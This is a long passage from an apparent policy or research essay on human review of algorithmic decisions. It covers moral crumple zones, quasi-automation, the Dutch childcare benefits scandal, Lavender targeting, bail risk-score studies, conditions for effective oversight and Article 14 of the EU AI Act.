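One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that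 the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame stopped with them, even though designers had given them misleading instruments and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

She saw the same pattern forming after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. There was some basis for blaming the driver, who may have been watching a video at the time. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

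Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s when technicians typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer, and patients' lawyers pursued the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had traced the fault. Moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, widely reported accident, when the operator is the only person visible.

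Her article is about public blame rather than legal liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) addresses liability, and concludes that failures in these arrangements are often outside the reviewer's control and that the law should assign responsibility without "scapegoating".

### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for a system that is effectively automated because the person in it only rubber-stamps the results. In one of his examples, software uses airline booking records and social media to calculate the probability that a passenger belongs to some criminal group, and border police receive the result. Officers can in theory ignore it, but Wagner argues that in practice they search whomever the software picks out, partly because their superiors use each search to test and adjust the software. The officer is personally liable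 for a wrongful search, while the developers are not.

The evidence for this example is thin. Wagner's claim that officers follow every lead is based on conversations with people who know the field. He also cites an estimate that border guards in the European Union have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That estimate is for ordinary passport checks, and he infers that officers would have no more time for an alert.

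His list of warning signs is more useful. He suspects quasi-automation when reviewers have little time, few qualifications, little support and incomplete information, must adapt to the software, and carry heavy liability but rarely disagree with its output. Rare disagreement is ambiguous, since reviewers also have little to reject when the software is nearly always right, but giving them heavy liability and little time is harder to excuse.

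### The faults of both parts

Macnish expected people and software to make up for each other's weaknesses. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that combining them can instead produce the faults of both and some new ones. They call the mistaken assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering practice of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at".

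Their example is a self-driving car, which can follow the curves of a motorway but may not be able to handle strange debris in the road. People are better at dealing with the unexpected, but a driver who is given control after an hour with nothing to do may be tired or distracted, and cannot take over in an instant. American safety investigators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed back control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to react.

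Crootof and her co-authors suggest that Tesla may have wanted its drivers to take the blame. The timing of the handover alone cannot show that, since software may also give up control because it can no longer handle the situation. But they are right that manufacturers have a reason to hand over late if the law tends to hold the driver liable after a handover.

They do not conclude that people should be removed from such systems. They want lawmakers to state the person's purpose, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions to those affected or slowing the process down, and then to regulate the whole system so that the person can fulfil it. A reviewer who explains decisions needs different information and training from one who catches mistakes.

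### Humanwashing

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They coined their title by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues but omits the damage it does. Humanwashing means using phrases about human involvement to make a system look good without disclosing what the person does.

The word "loop" in "human in the loop" once had an exact meaning. A remotely operated robot sends sensor readings to a person, who sends instructions back. A decision about a benefit claim forms no such loop, because the result goes to the claimant. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase suggests a degree of control that nobody has demonstrated. They advise anyone who meets it to ask whether the person helps train the software or makes decisions with it, what effect that person is supposed to have, and whether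 there is evidence of that effect. They have not yet studied particular organisations, so it remains unknown how common humanwashing is.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used software to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A high score sent the file to a caseworker for manual review, but the caseworker received no explanation of the score. Amnesty International described the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

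This left the caseworker with a suspicion but nothing specific to check. A caseworker who found nothing wrong could not tell whether the software had made a mistake or had detected something they had missed. The caseworker also could not see that an applicant's nationality had helped to raise the score, so the review could not correct the bias in the selection.

The authority stopped parents' payments and demanded back whole years of allowance, sometimes because of a missing signature. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and many fell deep into debt.

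The software was only part of the cause. Officials and courts had interpreted the law as requiring full repayment even for small errors, and some investigations began with suspicions about a childcare agency rather than a risk score. Without explanations, caseworkers were poorly equipped to correct the software, but this is not evidence that they approved whatever it flagged.

The case also fits Green's account better than Elish's. As Green would expect, the tax authority had built a review that could not work as a safeguard. But the blame spread beyond the caseworkers, and the whole Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. As with the Therac-25, the harm came to light slowly, and investigators had time to look beyond the people who handled the files.

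### Lavender

Citing unnamed intelligence sources, Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine, that the Israeli army had used software of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants it could kill. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

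The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10%. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour, and the software would have wrongly identified about 18 of them. Checking that the target is male would catch the errors in which the software had marked a woman, but it would miss any man who merely resembled a militant in the data.

The army rejects this account. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also says that the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts at least partly compatible. The army was describing what its rules require, while the sources were describing what they say happened, so both could be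 true. Settling the matter would require records of how long analysts spent on each target and what they looked at.

The volume of targets gives some support to the sources' account. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* reports that such systems can generate more targets in a day than staff could produce in a year. The same number of staff could not have given each target as much attention as before. The article also stresses that Lavender is not a fully autonomous weapon, because officers approve the strikes. If the sources are right, 20 seconds of an officer's time was enough to keep the system out of that category, which is the kind of cover Green describes.

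### Green's remedy

Green would require the agency to show, in two stages, that the system is justified before adopting it. He does not want to remove reviewers and let the software decide.

In the first stage, the agency has to explain in writing why using the software is appropriate. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For other uses, whether the software is appropriate depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. To count as trustworthy, software must be open to inspection and have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and higher-stakes decisions require stricter standards.

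| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy software | Software decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps |

The usual arrangement, in which software recommends and a person approves, is not the default in any of the four boxes. An agency that wants it must show that people can oversee the software and that they make better decisions with it. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would do the job. If the results are good, the agency may proceed but must keep monitoring how staff use the software, for example by checking overrides for racial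 disparities. Without such evidence, regulators should assume that oversight does not work.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the software is used. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology and to publish a report for discussion at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could follow their existing procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

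The procedure would also change who answers for failures. The leaders who signed the justification would have to defend it. Reviewers could still be held responsible, but Green would judge them by whether anyone could reasonably have done what their employer asked.

### Replies to Green

If critics persuade an agency that its reviewers are useless, it may drop the reviewers and keep the software, even though weak review can be better than none. In the earlier example of a crowd of 100,000, the software raised 17 wrong alerts. An operator who caught only one in five of them would spare three or four people a police stop, though any correct alerts the operator dismissed would count against that. Green would reply that the agency could also give up the software. People would then make the decisions alone, and Green does not ask them to pass the test he sets for people working with software.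 Operators in the British control rooms of the 1990s, who watched black people and teenagers for no obvious reason, might well have failed that test.

Some reviewers do catch errors. Green cites an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse and neglect in a Pennsylvania county, and acknowledges that staff there overrode many of its mistakes. This counts against his claim that policymakers must stop relying on human oversight, but much less against his remedy. An agency with results like Allegheny's could submit them as evidence, but an agency without its own results could not use Allegheny's, because its software, staff and caseload would be different.

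The weakest part of the proposal is probably public approval. Green admits that getting the public properly involved remains "an open challenge". Councillors would depend largely on a report written by the agency that wants the software, and benefit claimants have less time to comment than the companies that sell such systems. A majority may also approve a system whose mistakes fall mainly on a minority. If approval becomes routine, it gives the software the same kind of cover as a reviewer who rubber-stamps its decisions, but with more authority because an elected body has endorsed it.

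### Auditing the institution first

An auditor who shared Green's view would examine the institution's reasons for relying on human review before observing any reviewer. The auditor would collect what the institution has told the public, courts and its own board about human oversight, and ask for the evidence behind each statement. That evidence should date from before the system went into use and cover people and software working together. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Essex Police's software would not be enough, because it left out the operators.

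An auditor next needs to find out whether the organisation could act on unfavourable findings. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call oversight "fictional human oversight" when reviewers lack the practical capacity to judge independently. They recommend that organisations set a minimum review time for critical decisions, name someone responsible for the whole system, and decide in advance which failures would make them stop using it. An auditor can check each of these in documents and budgets. For example, dividing the reviewers' working hours by the number of cases gives the most time they could have spent on each case, on average.

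To find out where responsibility falls in practice, the auditor would ask whom the organisation disciplined or retrained after each serious error, and whether it also reconsidered the decision to buy the software, the threshold or the workload. If the organisation only ever warned caseworkers, it is probably using them as a moral crumple zone. Where a public body approved the system, the auditor would check whether that body had ever rejected or changed a proposal. If it never had, its approval may be a formality.

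A system can fail this audit before the auditor opens any case files if nobody has tested its reviewers. The reviewers may be good at their job, but until someone tests them, the organisation has no grounds for telling the public that they make the software safe.

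## The case for limiting human judgement where software predicts better

When researchers test people and statistical rules on the same predictions, the rules are usually slightly more accurate. Some economists and psychologists conclude that organisations should narrow or remove a reviewer's discretion wherever software predicts better. Like Green, they want evidence that reviewers help. If the reviewers fail that test, Green would have the agency reconsider the software, while supporters of this view would keep the software and restrict the reviewers.

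### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case by judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them the same way every time. He reviewed twenty studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* reports that the formulas consistently beat skilled people. Clinical psychologists responded with hostility and disbelief, but later reviews continued to test the question, including one by Grove and colleagues that *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* describes as covering 136 studies.

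The average advantage of statistical prediction over human judgement is small. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey of work in psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that put it at 0.12 standard deviations. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* points out that averages over such different fields are hard to apply to a particular decision, and simple rules of thumb have sometimes beaten the statistical models. Meehl's finding is therefore a good reason for an organisation to test a formula against its own staff, but the organisation cannot infer from it which will predict better.

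Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Some judges are generally harsher than others, and judges also disagree about which defendants are dangerous. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan apply the term to American criminal courts, where the same judge also treats similar cases differently from day to day. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that asylum and immigration judges' decisions vary enormously even when courts assign cases at random.

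Noise adds to error even when judges are right on average. The average squared error of a set of estimates equals the square of their bias (how far the average is from the truth) plus the square of their noise (how widely they scatter around that average). Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 20%. Half the judges put it at 10% and half at 30%, so they have no bias but a noise of 10 points, and their squared error is 100. A formula that always answers 25% has a bias of 5 points and no noise, so its squared error is 25, which makes it more accurate than the judges despite its bias.

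### Outcomes that nobody sees

The best-known tests of this view concern bail. An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, mainly by predicting whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Researchers can check that prediction only for defendants the judge released, because people in jail have no chance to miss court. This is called the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome of a case.

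Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. Software would also release 80, but only 70 of them are people the judge released, and 8 of those 70 commit misconduct. The judge jailed the other ten, so their behaviour on release is unknown. If none of them would have committed misconduct, the software's rate is 8 in 80, or 10%. If all of them would have, it is 18 in 80, or 22.5%. The software may be much better or much worse than the judge, and there is no way to tell which from the court's records.

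If released, the ten might have behaved differently from other defendants with similar records, because the judge may have jailed them for something the records leave out, such as a threat to a witness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges act on unrecorded information, the data yield only a range of possible answers unless researchers add assumptions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the same problem affects other decisions that screen people in or out. An employer, for instance, never learns how well the rejected applicants would have worked.

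### Kleinberg and colleagues on bail

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided much of the problem by using differences between judges. Courts in New York City assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and use software to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk to jail. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are on record and researchers can compare them with those of the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the software's 80 commit misconduct, the software chose better whom to jail.

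This comparison does not cover people whom even the lenient judges jailed, so for them Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have known.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, courts that followed the software's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in crime. "Crime" mostly meant failing to appear in court. The courts could have made these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

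The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk defendants charged with serious ones as dangerous. Stricter judges took their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of jailing the next-riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. The model applied the judges' habits consistently, which suggests that noise accounted for some of their errors.

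A later analysis of the same data supports a narrower remedy than replacing judges altogether. Rambachan (2024) made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting software decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether software should decide every case depended on how one weighed the harm of jailing defendants against the harm of misconduct.

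### Judges who override a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw risk scores and could override the software's recommendations, unlike the New York judges, who were not reviewing the software that Kleinberg and colleagues tested. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. The software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

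A judge might override the software because she thinks its prediction about a defendant is wrong, or because she wants to release more people. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the software would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. For example, if a judge releases 85% of defendants, 17% of those released commit misconduct, and the rate would have been 15% among the 85% with the lowest risk scores, the judge's discretion has raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points.

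The software's rate includes people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers again relied on the nearly random assignment of cases. When a judge released almost everyone below a certain score, they could observe how nearly all such defendants behaved. Where no judge was that lenient, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Without random assignment, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the software.

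On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

The better judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts in the software's formula in similar ways but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants.

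The setting gave judges few chances to learn information the software lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. Still, Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from hiring, where Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode the recommendations ended up with worse employees.

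### Experiments on people and software together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. For decisions between fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27.

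The result depended heavily on whether people or the software performed better alone. Adding software produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the software alone when the software was better. One set of experiments shows this difference between two tasks that used the same interface and equally accurate software.

| Task | Software alone | People alone | Together |
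|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If so, reviewers are least able to correct software in the tasks where it outperforms them. But the experiments varied so widely that their average result is a poor guide to any single workplace, and many participants were crowdworkers or students.

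The pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison does not establish a cause.

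### Two courtrooms where the answer changed

Software does not always make better decisions than judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The judge then required cash bail or released the defendant without it.

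Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike, so roughly the same number in each would offend if released. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 150 released defendants offend in the first and 130 in the second. The judge must have imposed bail on about 20 more would-be offenders in the second group. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of would-be offenders or either group's error rate.

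Seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The trial never used the score alone to decide cases, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits on how well it would have done. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail orders more often than the judge's decisions did. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary bail order counted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a mistaken release. For violent crime, they were preferable even if it counted only 0.35 times as heavily. The score was not clearly better at any weighting they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

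They then gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same facts about each defendant, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Much stronger models now exist, but they might not do much better with the same facts, which were only age, charges and criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that complex models gain little over simple ones when they have so few variables.

In Utah, the PSA was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second randomised trial, in which judges who had not seen the score demanded cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases. Judges who saw the score did so in 46.1%. The evidence for limiting discretion comes from particular software, judges and courts, so an agency cannot assume that a result from elsewhere applies to its own decisions.

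### One prediction, several purposes

A risk score usually predicts one thing, such as whether a defendant will be arrested if released. A good decision also depends on what the alternative to release would achieve. Two defendants might each have a 40% risk of missing court, but if bail would make the first turn up and have no effect on the second, it makes sense only for the first. Imai and colleagues tested different ways of valuing the outcomes in Utah, including the harm of bail itself and regret over imposing it needlessly. Whether judges did better with the score depended on those values. The more harm the researchers attributed to cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

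Sentencing is harder still, because a judge may also consider punishment and deterrence. In Virginia, judges departed from a sentencing score partly according to age, marital status and employment, usually towards leniency. Some of this may have been mercy rather than bad prediction. But the departures also varied by race, with longer sentences for Black people, which mercy cannot explain. The case for limiting discretion is stronger for bail, where the law often restricts judges to predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results whether they counted missed court dates, new arrests or only violent arrests.

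Past bias in the data is a more serious objection. Courts record arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend on where the police patrol. As in Macnish's shoplifting example, software trained on such records can reproduce their bias, and it will score better for doing so if the comparison also uses arrests to define the right answer. A judge who rightly discounted arrests in a heavily policed district would appear to be making mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues used missed court dates as their main outcome, which is a better test because missed dates depend less on policing.

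A formula also cannot take account of a fact it has no field for. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, when he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But people think they have found such exceptions too often. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of the judges would have done as well by tossing a coin. Software that can read a police statement will miss fewer relevant facts than a score built from nine boxes on a form, but it will still miss whatever nobody wrote down.

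Supporters can meet this objection by limiting overrides rather than abolishing them. An agency might let reviewers override a recommendation only when they can name a relevant fact the software lacked. Some critics would reject even this, because they think people are owed an individual judgement however accurate the software is.

### Comparing software, people and both

An auditor who held this view would make the same three-way comparison needed to test Macnish's claim. The agency would first have to state which outcomes matter and how much worse one kind of error is than another, since the trials in Wisconsin and Utah show that the ranking can depend on those choices. The auditor would also hold the number of people flagged or detained constant, to avoid mistaking a reviewer's leniency for inaccuracy.

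The auditor would then ask whether overrides improve the results. The records eventually show what happened after a judge released someone against the software's advice, but they can't show what a person jailed against its advice would have done if released. An auditor who looked only at the records would therefore miss every needless detention. If the agency assigns cases at random, the auditor can fill much of that gap.

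Even a clear overall result may not show whose discretion to limit. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average and could estimate what share of the judges beat the software, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones did. A smaller agency might learn that its reviewers' overrides do harm overall but not be able to tell which few reviewers it should still allow to override the software.

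## The case that human review works when certain conditions are met

Some reviewers improve on the software. Staff in Allegheny County overrode many of its mistakes, and about one in ten of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the risk score. On the fourth view of the reviewer, mixed results like these mean that human review works only when reviewers have the power, knowledge, concentration and motives the job needs. An auditor can look for most of these before counting any errors.

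### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of review is to reduce risk. On their account, a reviewer can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it (causal power), and if the reviewer knows when to take that action (epistemic access), is in a state to carry it out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions).

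Suppose software proposes to stop a woman's benefit because tax records show wages she did not declare, but the wages belong to someone else with the same name. A caseworker must approve or reject the proposal, and the case can go wrong in four ways.

If the caseworker lacks causal power, they can spot the mix-up and click "reject", but the click has no effect and the payment system still stops the money. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option, and give a stop button that does not work as one example.

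A caseworker without epistemic access could save the payment with a rejection, but the screen shows only a name and a risk score, so the caseworker has no way to learn whose the wages are. The Dutch caseworkers who received unexplained scores were in roughly this position.

A caseworker may have the tax record on the screen and a working button but still lack self-control, because after reading hundreds of nearly identical files they can no longer concentrate. This need not be the caseworker's fault. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

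An alert and well-informed caseworker who lacks fitting intentions sees the mistake and lets it stand, perhaps out of dislike for the claimant or because the office rewards closed cases. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist university admissions reviewer who overrides the software when it ranks applicants of colour highly.

On their account, a reviewer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the result, perhaps jointly with the employer. This helps to identify the moral crumple zones that Elish described. If the caseworker could not have known about the mix-up, it is wrong to blame them, regardless of their job description.

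How fully each condition must be met depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while the reviewer of an admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem. A measure can also help review in one way and harm it in another. Holding reviewers accountable may make them more attentive, but if they have to file a report every time they override the software, some will stop overriding it.

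### Assumptions to give up

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, drew on these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). The paper rejects twelve common assumptions about systems that include a person. Organisations assume, for example, that software will hand difficult cases to a person, that reviewers know what they are expected to do, that anyone with the formal right to override the software can use it, and that explanations help people to find errors.

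Poland's employment service shows that a formal right to override an algorithm may have little effect. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

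In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the main problem was staff motivation. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax data, and differences often led to debt notices. The EDPS thinks that staff had, in theory, the power and understanding to stop wrong notices. But managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

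EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is fully automated if reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, even if a person makes every final decision. Its example is the police force in Durham, England, which in 2017 introduced software that classed suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers decided what happened to each suspect, but they often followed the software. A force that accepted the presumption would have to ask whether the software was good enough to decide alone. EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, so the presumption is advice about managing risk. It gives no figure for how much reliance is too much.

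Most of its recommendations are for the employer. Reviewers should have secure jobs, enough time, and no reason to fear the consequences of overriding the software. Their training should include examples of the software's failures, which can reduce automation bias. When a decision is not urgent, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's. The employer can add a second reviewer, collect feedback from the people affected, and insert fictional cases to keep reviewers alert, as airports do with luggage scans. After an error, the employer should examine the design, workload and procedures before blaming the reviewer.

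EDPS agrees with Green that human review cannot fix a bad system. It would reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, and suggests public evaluation and approval before an organisation puts a system into service.

### Planning for reviewers who fail

Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to audit, because nobody can inspect a reviewer's motives. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes arranging institutions so that less depends on the motives and abilities of any one person. Laux would plan for some reviewers to be incompetent or corrupt, just as democracies expect this of some officials and jurors and so hold regular elections and put twelve people on a jury.

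Laux distinguishes people who help to make a decision, such as caseworkers, from people who check it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal panels. People in either role may lack competence or have bad incentives, and Laux offers six principles to deal with this:

- The organisation justifies the system, and its reliance on reviewers, with evidence.
- Auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on one client for repeat work.
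- Groups, rather than individuals, take decisions.
- No institution has too wide a remit.
- People can challenge the oversight in court.
- The organisation discloses how the oversight works, including, in EDPS's summary, whether it is genuine or merely symbolic and how well reviewers did in tests.

These principles have drawbacks. An auditor who moves on takes knowledge of the system with them, so Laux recommends only some rotation, along with a minimum level of competence. Groups can amplify their members' errors instead of cancelling them out.

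An organisation's own norms may also defeat the approach. EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, and others from software that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A second reviewer from the same company might well have done the same.

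### Breaking the conditions down

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break these conditions down further in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, using a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Under knowledge, they ask whether the relevant information is available and whether reviewers notice it and interpret it correctly. In a benefits office, for example, caseworkers might overlook a payslip because it is three menus deep, and an auditor who asked only whether they could open it would miss the problem. Under power, they ask whether the reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and whether doing so is practical given the effort, cost and time it takes.

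They also argue that effective oversight often needs several layers. A caseworker can correct one claim but may never discover that the software wrongly flags seasonal workers nationwide. Someone has to study the results across many cases and get the software retrained, and a compliance officer has to be able to insist on the retraining.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting these arrangements, which auditors can use. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that two people had formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. The operator and the officer in Essex could do the same.

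*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which participants from psychology and computer science checked a language model's grading of student answers and then said what they needed as reviewers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the model's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline grades. They wanted a clear idea of their job, some insight into how the model decided, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other reviewers.

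Faas and colleagues used research on what makes work satisfying to turn these wishes into twelve design considerations. The participants drew their preferred interfaces on paper, so it is unknown whether anyone would catch more errors using these interfaces.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns several of the conditions into legal duties. They apply to high-risk systems, including many of those used in public administration, hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, suppliers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

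- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws a similar contrast with EU data protection law, where the test is whether a person took part in the decision.

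Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 reflects causal power, epistemic access and self-control but contains very little about intentions, because the law regulates what people do. They also point out that the article covers the system's output but does not mention its input. A caseworker could fully understand a risk score without knowing that it was based on someone else's wages. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A supplier can warn caseworkers about the bias but does not control the targets their office sets for them.

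A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate, even though a police mistake may lead to a wrongful arrest.

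The rule requires two people to confirm a match, so one sceptical reviewer is enough to stop a wrong one. How much this helps depends on how independently the two judge. Laux, writing about the draft Act, objected that it gave no reason for requiring two people, and thought that a group needs at least three members to gain from pooling their judgements, but the rule does not depend on pooling.

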